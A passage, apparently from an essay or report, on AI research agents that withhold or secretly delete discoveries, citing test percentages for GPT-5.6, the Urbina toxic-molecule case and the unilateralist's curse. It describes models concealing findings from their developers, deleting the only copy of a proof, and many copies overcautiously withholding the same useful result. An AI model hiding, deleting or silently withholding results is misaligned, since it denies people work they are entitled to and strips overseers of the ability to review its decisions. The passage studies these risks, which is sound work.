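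The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 would hide a discovery in a real laboratory. But they show that models can differ sharply in the same situation, and that a laboratory cannot assume its research agent will report everything it finds.

Secretly deleting a result is more drastic than withholding it, as human researchers have done. When Urbina and colleagues withheld their list of toxic molecules, they still published the warning and could have released the list later. If a model deletes the only copy of a proof, its developers cannot review the decision or prepare for someone else to make the same discovery. A model that says it has left out a finding at least lets them ask why.

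Models also change how the unilateralist's curse works, because many laboratories may rely on copies of one model, and those copies will tend to make the same mistakes. If the model is too cautious, it could withhold the same useful finding from all of them, and a vote among a hundred copies would do little to correct the error.
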